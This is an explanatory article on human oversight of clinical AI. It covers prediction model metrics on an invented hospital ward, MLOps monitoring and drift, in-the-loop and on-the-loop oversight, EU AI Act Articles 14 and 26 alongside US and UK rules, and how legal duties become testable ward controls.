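# Human oversight of clinical AI: turning legal duties into working controls while keeping automation useful

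## Clinical machine learning and the meaning of human oversight

Human oversight of clinical AI means the arrangements that let named people monitor an AI system in patient care and intervene to reduce its risks. The person who monitors the system, often a nurse or a doctor, is the overseer. The provider is the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, usually a hospital. Some laws now require oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to understand, override and stop high-risk systems. To comply, a hospital has to decide who looks at which outputs, what that person may change and when to switch the system off. Those decisions also affect how useful the system is, because hospitals buy these systems to save staff time or to notice sick patients earlier, and every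 human check uses some of the time saved.

### What a clinical prediction model does

Many clinical AI systems are prediction models. They use data about a patient, such as age, heart rate and blood results, to score the patient's risk of an event such as death or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital sets a cut-off, and a score above it raises an alert. A training algorithm derives the formula for the score from the records of past patients whose outcomes are known.

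Consider an invented ward model, with round figures that keep the arithmetic easy. It scores 1,000 patients a day, of whom 50 will deteriorate.

| | Will deteriorate | Will stay stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients for whom the model raises an alert, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of stable patients for whom it raises none, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. Although the sensitivity and specificity seem high, a nurse who answers every alert will find a stable patient about seven times in ten. Stable patients outnumber deteriorating ones by 19 to 1, so a 10% error rate among them produces 95 false alerts, more than the total number of deteriorating patients.

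For the same reason, a positive predictive value from one setting is a poor guide to the value in another. Spadacini (2026), in *Clinical MLOps*, tested a model that predicts death within 48 hours among intensive care patients and reported a sensitivity of 78.1%, a specificity of 83.3% and a positive predictive value of 61.2%. Those figures imply that about a quarter of the test patients died within that time. That is a high share, and the paper does not give the actual death rate. On the invented ward, where 5% of patients deteriorate, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would raise about 198 alerts a day, of which only 39 (20%) would be correct.

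### From training to withdrawal

Spadacini, an engineer at Nuvyta in Milan, trained that model on MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. It uses 17 variables from a patient's first 24 hours of data, including age, blood lactate and whether the patient was on a ventilator. Spadacini trained it on admissions from 2008 to 2016 and validated it on admissions from 2017 to 2019, which were not used in training. Splitting the records by date is closer to real use, where practice has changed since the training data, than splitting them at random, which can overstate a model's performance by mixing old and new patients in both sets. On the later patients, the model reached an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) of 0.847. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who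 survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A model that performs well at one hospital may not do so at another. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of 25 earlier reviews, cites the Epic Sepsis Model as an example. Independent researchers tested it when it was already in widespread use and found that it was poor at distinguishing septic patients from others, had low sensitivity and could burden staff with many alerts. This is a reason to validate a model locally before release, often with a silent trial, in which the model scores live patients without showing staff the scores and the hospital counts the alerts they would have had to answer.

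Monitoring begins after release and is chiefly for drift, a change in patients, care or data that makes a model's past performance a poor guide to its present performance. Drift is possible but not certain. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, from several fields, got worse over time, but notes that this figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will. If performance falls, the article recommends finding the cause before retraining the model. It also recommends that every update have a documented approval and a way to restore the previous version. Some models eventually reach the end of their use, and *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* counts replacement as part of the normal life cycle. Withdrawal also needs preparation, because the ward must be in a safe state once the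 model is off, with a fallback way of working that protects patients.

Hospitals do not reliably follow this sequence. El Arab and colleagues found that the reviews consistently recommended monitoring after release. They also found that the field had weak standards for when and how to act on a warning, and few mature reports from systems in routine care.

### What MLOps automates, and what it leaves out

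Software engineers already have routines for much of this work, called machine learning operations, or MLOps. *Update Opacity* (2026) takes its definition from Kreuzberger and colleagues, who describe MLOps as a set of practices and a development culture that cover a machine learning product from its first design to its monitoring and scaling. Day to day, MLOps is a chain of tools that store the code and input data, run the training, record which data each model version came from, test and install each release, and track the running service.

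Organisations differ in how much of the chain they automate. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) ranks them on Microsoft's five-level scale. At level 0, people run scripts by hand and nobody tracks the model's performance. Training is automated at level 2 and release at level 3. At level 4, retraining is continuous and improvements go live without a person starting them.

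In health care, the top of that scale is contested. *Maturity Framework for Operationalizing Machine Learning Applications in Health Care* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and rated 13 as fully mature because they combined continuous monitoring with continual learning, in which the model retrains on new data when its performance falls to a preset level. Spadacini considers automated retraining on drift a defect because it can expose patients to a model nobody has validated, and would have a drift alert trigger human review instead. Li and colleagues also want human oversight around the automated pipeline, which narrows the disagreement. Their 19 studies include proofs of concept as well as working systems, so the count of 13 describes engineering designs more than hospital practice.

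The larger gap is in what the tools measure. Standard monitoring covers response times, throughput, error rates, and statistical shifts in the inputs and scores. Suppose that on the invented ward the laboratory changes how it reports a blood test, and the model's sensitivity drops from 80% to 60%. The servers run normally, and alerts fall from 135 a day to 125, which could pass for an ordinary quiet day. But missed patients double from 10 a day to 20, and some of the additional ten get treatment late. A missed patient produces no alert for staff to question. Overall figures can also hold steady while a model gets worse for particular groups of patients, as described in work by Finlayson and colleagues that Spadacini cites. To find such failures, the hospital has to link each score to what later happened to the patient. Spadacini lists the absence of that link among the gaps in standard MLOps.

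Clinical MLOps fills these gaps with the engineering and governance routines a hospital uses to release, monitor, update and withdraw models in patient care. Much of the governance concerns the role people have in relation to the system.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The usual vocabulary for human oversight comes from two documents by the High-Level Expert Group on AI. These are *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which named three approaches to oversight, and a follow-up checklist, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020). A sepsis alert shows how the three approaches differ. At two in the morning, the sepsis score of a patient recovering from bowel surgery passes the cut-off for an alert.

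With a human in the loop, the alert opens a draft order for blood cultures and antibiotics, which takes effect only when a doctor signs it. If the doctor is busy with another patient, the order waits. The checklist describes this as a capability for human intervention "in every decision cycle of the system". *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces the guidelines' own caveat that in many cases this "is neither possible nor desirable".

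With a human on the loop, the system pages the rapid response team and orders the blood tests by itself. The nurse in charge sees this on a screen and can cancel, but if the nurse is away from the screen, the team comes anyway.

The checklist defines a human in command as someone who oversees the system's overall activity and decides when and how to use it, including whether to use it at all. In this role, the hospital's safety committee has noticed that surgery itself raises heart rate and temperature, making most alerts soon after an operation false, so it has switched the system off for those patients. The model may still calculate the score, but no alert reaches the ward, and staff rely on their usual observation rounds.

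*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a sharper test for whether a person is in the loop or on the loop, based on what happens if they do nothing. The person is in the loop if no output can take effect without them, and on the loop if it takes effect anyway. An "approve" button and a five-minute window to cancel may look alike on a screen, but if a doctor isn't there to approve, a patient who needs treatment has to wait, whereas if a nurse isn't there to cancel, a false alarm goes through. The paper also divides work on the loop into watching in real time, reviewing logs afterward, and setting limits before the system runs. Only watching in real time can change a current decision.

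None of these positions guarantees that anyone checks the system's output. A doctor who signs every draft order unread is in the loop, but Baum and Laux would not call that oversight. They reserve the word for someone who is prepared and positioned to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. They treat this as a role on the loop, even when the same doctor also signs the orders. Their definition is narrower than common usage, but it highlights a conflict between the two roles, because someone whose signature keeps the process moving is poorly placed to monitor it independently. They also describe a clinician who has worked with an intensive care warning system for so long that they have adopted its way of assessing risk. That clinician can still override an alert, but with less independent judgment.

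The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, similarly argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person to a decision process does not inherently improve its outcomes. The EDPS considers oversight effective only if it tangibly improves those outcomes.

### Measuring what the overseer adds

Two rates measure that effect. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the overseer corrects. An override is a person's decision to replace the system's output with their own. The wrongful override rate is the share of the system's correct outputs that the overseer changes to wrong ones.

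Suppose a nurse on the invented ward reviews all 135 alerts and dismisses 70, of which 66 are false and 4 are true. The catch rate is 66 of 95 false alerts, or 69%, and the wrongful override rate is 4 of 40 true alerts, or 10%. The response team now gets 65 calls instead of 135, and 55% of them are right, up from 30%. But the ward now picks up 36 of its 50 deteriorating patients, down from 40 with the model alone.

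The catch rate and the wrongful override rate have to be read together, because a nurse who dismisses every alert scores 100% on both and one who dismisses none scores zero on both. Both rates also depend on the denominator. Counted over all 1,000 outputs, the model makes 105 errors, made up of the 95 false alerts and 10 silent misses, and the nurse's catch rate falls to 63%. Reviewing alerts more carefully would not help those 10 patients, because the model raised no alert for them. The wrongful override rate falls to 4 of the 895 correct outputs, under half a percent, but those four are patients about to deteriorate. Catch rates in practice depend partly on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

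### Spadacini's four layers

Spadacini's framework, published in February 2026, adds four layers of controls to an ordinary MLOps pipeline in an attempt to build oversight into it.

The privacy layer limits a model to the data it needs, encrypts that data, isolates the software that runs the model, and checks before each use that the patient's consent covers the purpose. The second layer, clinical observability, links predictions to outcomes, compares performance by age, sex and ethnicity, tests for drift, and shows clinicians how uncertain each score is. The third layer, an audit trail, keeps a tamper-evident record of every prediction, including the time, the exact model version, the inputs under a pseudonym, the output, and the person or system that requested it.

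Human governance makes up the fourth layer, and it has four parts:

- **Overrides.** A qualified clinician can reject any recommendation without extra paperwork. The system logs each override and the hospital watches the rate, because a very high rate and a rate of zero both call for a closer look.
- **Escalation thresholds.** Under preset conditions, such as high uncertainty or a drift alert, the system withholds its recommendation and sends the case to a person.
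- **Periodic review.** Qualified staff go through performance, fairness, incidents and documentation at fixed intervals, for example every quarter, whether or not an alarm has gone off.
- **Incident response.** A written protocol sets out who contains a failure, who tells whom, and when patients must hear of it.

Spadacini labels this layer "human-in-the-loop", but by Baum and Laux's test most of it is work on the loop, since people choose the thresholds in advance and carry out the quarterly review afterwards. An escalation threshold can turn on-the-loop oversight into in-the-loop oversight, because a case that would have gone through by default now waits for a person. Mixing the two is sensible. In a checklist, the EDPS (2026) likewise advises fitting oversight to the context and level of risk, with more formal and fail-safe processes where the risk is high.

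Spadacini wants the controls to leave automation as strong as before while keeping it "bounded by accountable, informed human control". The claim to test is that people can set limits on a clinical system without making it less useful. Usefulness here means the gain in outcomes, accuracy, speed or staff time over care without the system.

The paper offers little evidence either way. Spadacini ran the pipeline on stored records, including a simulated case of drift, and no clinician used it on a patient, so there is no catch rate and no measure of time saved or lost. Spadacini calls for trials in live clinical settings and says it is plausible that stronger governance makes care safer, but that this still has to be tested. Oke (2026), in *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines*, credits the framework with consent checks, versioned records, outcome linkage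 and human oversight, but does not take its empirical or legal claims as given.

The hypothetical ward shows why the claim could fail. The nurse's review limited the model and spared the response team 66 unnecessary calls a day, but it also left four more deteriorating patients without a call. Whether the review makes the system more useful depends on how much the unnecessary calls would have burdened the team, how long the review took, and how soon someone found the four patients by other means.

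## What the law requires, and from whom

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires the hospital to appoint people who are able to oversee it. Neither article sets a catch rate or the number of alerts that the nurse on the invented ward should review. Both apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include much but not all clinical software, and neither will bind anyone before December 2027.

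### What Article 14 asks of the design

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it has stood since 27 July 2026. Under the first paragraph, providers must design high-risk systems, including their screens and other interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The Article does not define "effectively". Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. This applies in particular to risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. A provider therefore cannot offer oversight as a substitute for a sound model.

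Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify them in advance for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in an on-screen warning that laboratory results have stopped arriving, and leave the hospital to ensure that someone covers the alerts during shift handover. A hospital that buys a system may therefore find that its staff must perform oversight tasks that the provider devised.

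The fourth paragraph lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". On the invented ward they might look like this:

- Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies. The nurse knows that the model misses one deteriorating patient in five, and can see when its data are incomplete.
- Remain aware of automation bias. The Act stresses this for systems that inform or recommend decisions that people then take, which describes most clinical models.
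- Interpret the output correctly. The nurse reads an alert as roughly a 30% chance of deterioration, and not as a diagnosis.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state through a stop button or a similar procedure.

The wording does not require one person to hold both the power to override an alert and the power to stop the system. Since an override affects one patient and a stop affects the whole ward, a hospital could leave overrides to the nurse and give the power to stop the system to a senior clinician on call. The item on automation bias covers only awareness of the tendency, and a person who is aware of it can still accept a wrong score on a night shift.

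Article 14 also does not require a human in the loop, except for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. In that case, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exemptions for policing and border control. The Act has no such rule for a diagnosis or a prescription, so the on-the-loop version of the sepsis alert could comply.

### What Article 26 asks of the hospital

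The provider is responsible for the system's design. Article 16, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces from the amended Act, requires providers to ensure that their systems meet the requirements of the section containing Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to use the system according to the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. If the hospital controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

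Authority and support are probably harder to supply than training. A nurse who has completed the training but needs a consultant's permission to dismiss an alert lacks authority. A nurse covering three wards at night may have the authority but no time to use it. The Act does not specify staffing levels and leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources. According to the law firm Cooley, the 2026 amendments replaced organisations' general duty to "ensure" AI literacy among staff with a duty on the Commission and member states to support it. Article 26's training requirement for overseers is a separate obligation.

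The Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the national device authorities, warns in its guidance (MDCG (2025)) against equating the Act's "deployer" with the device rules' "user", which includes individual health professionals. The organisation has the duty to arrange workable oversight, though a clinician who overlooks an error may still face questions under professional or liability law.

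A hospital can also become a provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that retrains a purchased sepsis model on its own patients would have to consider whether that is a substantial modification, which also depends on the rules for planned updates.

### Instructions, logs and incident reports

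Several other articles require the information that overseers need. The provider must build in automatic logging (Article 12) and write instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and the oversight measures (Article 13). It must also collect and analyse data on performance after sale (Article 72). The hospital must monitor the system according to those instructions and keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A six-month minimum is short for medicine, where a missed diagnosis can take years to discover. Later standards will have to specify much of what a log contains.

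If the hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. Article 26 also requires employers to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

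For medical devices, Article 73 divides the provider's incident reports between two systems. If the sepsis model misses a patient who then dies, the manufacturer reports the death through the existing device safety system. The AI Act's report covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, for example if the model kept missing patients of one ethnic group in a way that amounted to unlawful discrimination. A hospital needs a way to report both kinds of failure, and a breach of rights will rarely show up in a single case.

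### Which clinical systems are high-risk

The Act treats clinical decision support as high-risk only if it qualifies through one of the two routes in Article 6. Some systems qualify through neither, so the common claim that the Act treats all of them as high-risk is wrong.

Most clinical systems that qualify as high-risk do so under Article 6(1). Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* sets out the article's two conditions. The AI must be a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws must require a third party to assess the product before it goes on the market. The laws include the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR), which covers laboratory tests. The third party is a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies devices.

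The result depends on the device's risk class. The MDR has four, from class I (low risk) through IIa and IIb to III (high risk). Its Rule 11 puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A notified body must assess software in class IIa and above. The ward's sepsis model would therefore be high-risk, as would most software that reads scans or recommends treatment for individual patients.

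Tools that retrieve clinical guidelines without analysing a patient's data are generally not medical devices, nor are programs that plan staff rotas. Software in class I usually needs no notified body, so it does not meet the second condition. The same reasoning seems to exempt a model that a hospital builds for its own patients under the MDR's in-house rules, since no notified body assesses it. This exemption is awkward because a hospital-built sepsis model can miss patients just as a commercial one can. The 2026 amendments also narrowed what counts as a safety component. According to Cooley, an AI function that only assists users or improves performance does not automatically qualify if its failure would pose no risk to health or safety.

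The other route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Its entry on essential services includes systems that evaluate emergency calls or set priorities for dispatching ambulances, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Regardless of device class, this entry clearly covers software that ranks patients arriving at an emergency department. It less clearly covers models that monitor patients already on a ward or rank patients waiting for hip operations. The same part of the list also covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for public services, including health care.

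Annex III has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk because, for example, they perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, and profiling includes predicting an individual's health from personal data, as a triage score does. A program that only converted paper referral forms into a standard format might qualify for the exception.

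Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a vendor could not avoid these duties by adding an "approve" button. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, human involvement does not affect whether a system is classified as high-risk, because it changes neither the system's purpose nor the area in which people use it. High-risk systems must have human oversight. The draft also treats several linked AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, so a vendor could not avoid classification by splitting a triage tool into harmless-looking parts. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the consultation ran until 23 July 2026 and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are not binding, but market surveillance authorities are likely to start from them.

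### When the duties begin

The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley says the main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready.

| System | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, including emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices that need third-party assessment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

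An emergency triage product that is also a class IIa device appears in both rows, so its provider would be prudent to plan for the earlier date.

Cooley also lists 2 August 2030 as a new deadline, moved from 2026, for systems intended for public authorities. This does not fit Article 111, which contained the 2030 date from the start and concerns older systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. For systems intended for use by public authorities, that exemption ends on 2 August 2030. For example, a triage system that a public hospital has run since 2025 must comply by August 2030 even if the vendor never alters it, but a newly launched system installed in 2028 gets no extra time. Whether a public hospital counts as a "public authority" may depend on national law, because the Act does not define the term.

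The rules for older systems leave a sizeable gap. Cooley notes that they apply by type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model if its design stays materially unchanged. A private clinic could therefore buy a sepsis model in 2029 that never had to meet Article 14.

### The plan to move devices out of the Act's direct reach

The 2028 date may change. Annex I, the Act's list of product laws, has two parts. The high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, which now includes medical devices, alongside the products' own rules. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, such as aircraft and cars, but lawmakers are to take its requirements into account when they write rules for those sectors. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the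 Council* (2025) set out a reform of the two device regulations that would also change this list. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes the plan as making the device rules the primary framework.

Manufacturers had already sought a single route through device law in the Digital Omnibus. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) recounts that the Parliament backed this, but the Council's preference for parallel requirements won. The deal made the change for machinery but not for medical devices. The industry association argues that the MDR and IVDR already impose rigorous safety and performance requirements, so a second set adds paperwork and delays patients' access to new products without raising standards. The MDCG's guidance gives some reason to doubt the first part of that argument, because it finds that the device rules do not explicitly address risks specific to AI.

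Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, disputes how much duplication there would be. The Act already provides for one integrated assessment of a device and its AI. Team-NB also thinks developers would face the same requirements under either section, because a move to Section B would have transferred those requirements into the device regulations. It is worried about capacity, since notified bodies may need a new designation under the AI Act. The procedures might not open until early 2027, leaving less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices. Team-NB predicts bottlenecks and a failed implementation if nothing changes.

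Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines and patient safety, opposed an earlier version of the move, arguing that medical AI would keep its high-risk label but lose the obligations that give the label meaning. MedTech Europe replied in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that the Parliament had not deleted or weakened the requirements for devices.

Much of this dispute depends on what lawmakers write into the device rules, and the hospital's oversight duty deserves more attention than it gets. The provisions for Section B products refer to the Act's section on system requirements, which contains Article 14, the duty to design for oversight. The hospital's duty to appoint competent people with authority is in Article 26, in the next section. Device law is mostly addressed to manufacturers. If the reform follows the existing pattern, the design duty could pass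 into device law while the hospital's duty disappears, unless lawmakers add it separately. Team-NB's assurance that the requirements would be the same is about developers and does not address the hospital's duty.

The reform has moved quickly since the summer. In June, the Council of the EU's progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), recorded that several member states supported a single framework for device AI, while some wanted to add to the proposed powers to set AI requirements for the sector. On 3 December 2026, the Parliament's public health committee voted for a position that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, the German testing association TÜV-Verband objected that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent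 checks could create new risks for patients. Its members carry out such checks, so it has a commercial interest as well as expertise. The member states adopted their negotiating position on 8 December, and TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* again criticised lower safety requirements for AI. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027, and must then agree on a text with the Council.

The reform could also shrink the high-risk category. *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the proposal would revise how the device rules classify software. Any software that dropped to class I would normally no longer need a notified body, and so would no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1).

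### How GDPR Article 22 differs

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to hospitals. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. A patient whose case falls under the contract or consent exception can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. If the decision uses health data, the hospital also needs either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

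Article 22 of the GDPR gives patients a right, while Article 14 of the AI Act imposes a duty on providers whether or not any patient complains. If a doctor genuinely considers the case before deciding, the decision is no longer "solely" automated and Article 22 does not apply. The system is still high-risk under the AI Act, so the Article 14 duty remains.

A token signature is not enough to avoid Article 22. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it. The case was about loans, but the same reasoning could cover a hospital risk score that staff almost always follow. Article 22 would still do little for the ten patients a day whom the hypothetical model misses, because nobody tells them that a model scored them as safe, so they are unlikely to contest the score.

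### The United States: review as a way out of regulation

American law has no general counterpart to Article 14. The first question for software that supports clinicians is whether it is a medical device, which depends partly on whether the clinician can check it. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, decision support is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as patient records or guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

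The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains these conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026. To make independent review possible, it expects developers to describe the software's purpose, inputs, logic, underlying data and limitations in plain language. Urgency counts against an exemption because a clinician with minutes to act has little time to examine the reasoning. The 2022 version gave software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke as an example of a device, so the invented ward's model would probably count as a device in both Boston and Berlin. Under the 2026 revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, if it meets the remaining conditions.

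A vendor in the United States can gain a great deal by making its software easy to check, while in the EU the same feature only helps it comply. The American incentive is useful if clinicians do check. But the legal condition is only that the software enables them to, and a busy doctor can accept a well-explained recommendation without reading the explanation.

Unlike Article 14, some state laws require a person to be involved in particular decisions. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make that determination. A 2025 Texas law allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients about its use. An Illinois law passed the same year prohibits AI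 from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan AI generates. These laws do not specify how long a review must take or how many errors it must catch.

### The United Kingdom: existing rules and named officers

The UK has no AI Act. In Great Britain, clinical AI that qualifies as a medical device falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. These place much decision support software in the lowest class, which lets manufacturers certify it without outside assessment. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency plans to move more software into higher classes. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

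The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, with effect from February 2026. It defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" and permits such decisions more widely than before, subject to safeguards. Significant decisions that rely on health data remain more tightly restricted, so hospitals gain less new freedom than banks or retailers.

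The closest British equivalent to Article 26 is DCB0160, a clinical safety standard for health IT in England that is older than either law. It requires the organisation that deploys a system to keep a log of hazards, assess the risks before use and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. A companion standard, DCB0129, puts similar duties on the manufacturer. Both cover AI because they cover health software in general. They make a named clinician responsible for the safety case but do not require anyone to watch a model's individual outputs.

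## Turning a legal duty into a testable control

Article 14(4) lists five things an overseer must be able to do, but a hospital cannot check any of them as written. A nurse with a cancel button could count as "able to override" whether the nurse has ten minutes to use it or three more alerts waiting. An oversight control is a specific mechanism that carries out part of the duty and has an owner and a test it can fail. Many hospitals are far from having such controls. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) cites an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act's obligations.

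### From clause to control

The translation takes seven steps:

1. Take the exact legal clause, and split it if it contains more than one ability.
2. Describe a failure that would harm a patient or waste staff time if the overseer lacked that ability.
3. Work out the time available, from the moment someone could notice the failure to the moment when acting no longer helps.
4. Choose a measure that a person can carry out within that time.
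5. Name one owner for each part of the measure.
6. Decide which records would show whether it worked.
7. Write an acceptance test, and fix the pass mark before anyone sees the results.

Steps 2 to 4 follow the order of the headings in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's edition of a draft European standard on human oversight. Khan and Saeed (2026) address owners and evidence in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, which converts the legal duties on medical AI into documents an auditor can inspect. For oversight, the document is a protocol covering user roles, training, escalation criteria and override procedures. Their summary table assigns it to "provider/deployer", so the two organisations could each assume the other has done the work. Khan and Saeed derived their framework from legal analysis and have not tested it in practice.

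### Overriding an alert on the invented ward

Article 14(4)(d) covers four abilities: to not use the system in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. A hypothetical variant of the on-the-loop sepsis alert holds each page to the response team and each blood test order for ten minutes so that the nurse in charge can cancel them or send them at once.

Not using the system could mean switching it off for a patient in end-of-life care whose treatment plan rules out the response team. In an on-the-loop system, the call goes out if the nurse does nothing, so the nurse can disregard an alert only by overriding it. The nurse can also override the model by calling the team to a patient whom it scored as safe. Reversing an output means undoing something that has already happened. The nurse can recall the team or cancel a blood test nobody has taken yet, but if the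 system had started antibiotics, the nurse could not undo the first dose. The hospital therefore needs to know how long each effect remains reversible.

False alerts and missed deterioration both matter here. The model may raise a false alert for a patient whose heart rate is high after bowel surgery, drawing the team to that patient while someone else needs them. It may also give a deteriorating patient a low score. The nurse thinks the patient looks ill, but the screen lists only alerts and offers no way to disagree with the score.

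The nurse has ten minutes to deal with the false alert. Suppose the nurse takes three minutes to notice new alerts, then three minutes to judge and deal with each one. If two arrive together, the nurse finishes the second at minute nine. If three arrive together, the nurse finishes the third at minute twelve, after the call has gone out. The 135 daily alerts average about one every 11 minutes, but they will bunch because laboratories often return results in batches. Reviewing them also takes 6 hours 45 minutes of nursing time a day.

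When the AI misses a patient, no alert starts the clock for a response. The measure therefore cannot depend on an alert, and the nurse needs a direct way to call the team.

The screen shows the time left on each alert and has one button to cancel the call and another to send it. When three alerts are waiting, the system stops holding them and sends the calls, since an unnecessary visit does less harm than a late one. The provider is responsible for the timer and the buttons. The ward manager is responsible for the screen rota and for a written rule that the nurse may cancel without asking a doctor. The head of the response team is responsible for the rule that a nurse's call counts as much as the system's. The evidence for these controls is a log of when each alert appeared, what the nurse decided and when, and whether the call went out, along with a record of calls to patients without an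 alert.

The acceptance test has a technical half and a human half. For the technical half, testers try the cancel button 60 times, including during a network fault and a shift change. If it works every time, the hospital can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 5% of the time. (With no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*.) Testers also place calls for patients without an alert, and each call must reach the team within a minute.

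To test the human half, nurses work through simulated alerts at night staffing levels, sometimes two at once. Suppose the hospital requires them to cancel at least 60% of false alerts in time and no more than 5% of true ones. The nurse who earlier cancelled 66 of 95 false alerts and 4 of 40 true ones would meet the first requirement, if quick enough, but fail the second, with a wrongful override rate of 10%. However, 40 true alerts are too few for a firm verdict, because four errors in 40 are compatible with a long-run rate of anywhere from about 4% to 23%. To show a rate below 5% with 95% confidence, the hospital would need about 60 true alerts with no wrongful overrides, or several hundred with a few.

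If the nurses fail, the hospital could retrain them, add a second reviewer at busy hours, or drop the ten-minute hold and accept the false calls. The hold also delays the team's visits to patients who really are deteriorating.

### All five abilities

The same steps work for the other abilities in Article 14(4). The times and pass marks below are invented, and a real hospital would set its own.

| Ability | Failure on the ward | Time available | Control and owner | Evidence and acceptance test |
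|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand limits, monitor for anomalies | Laboratory feed stops and the model scores old results | 4 hours, until the next observation round | Warning on old results (provider); extra observations (nurse in charge) | Feed log; in 20 simulated failures, nurses respond within 30 minutes every time |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Tired nurse accepts scores without checking the patient | 3 minutes, the length of a review | Nurse records a view before seeing the score in a sample of cases (ward manager) | Both sets of answers; catch rate falls by no more than 10 points over a night shift |
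| (c) Interpret the output | Nurse treats an alert as a diagnosis | Until a doctor signs the antibiotic order | Alert shows that about 3 in 10 are correct (provider); training (ward manager) | Answers on sample screens; 9 in 10 nurses explain the alert correctly |
| (d) Not use, disregard, override or reverse | False alert sends the team to the wrong patient | 10 minutes | Cancel and send buttons (provider); authority to use them (ward manager) | Alert log; at least 60% of false alerts cancelled in time, and at most 5% of true ones |
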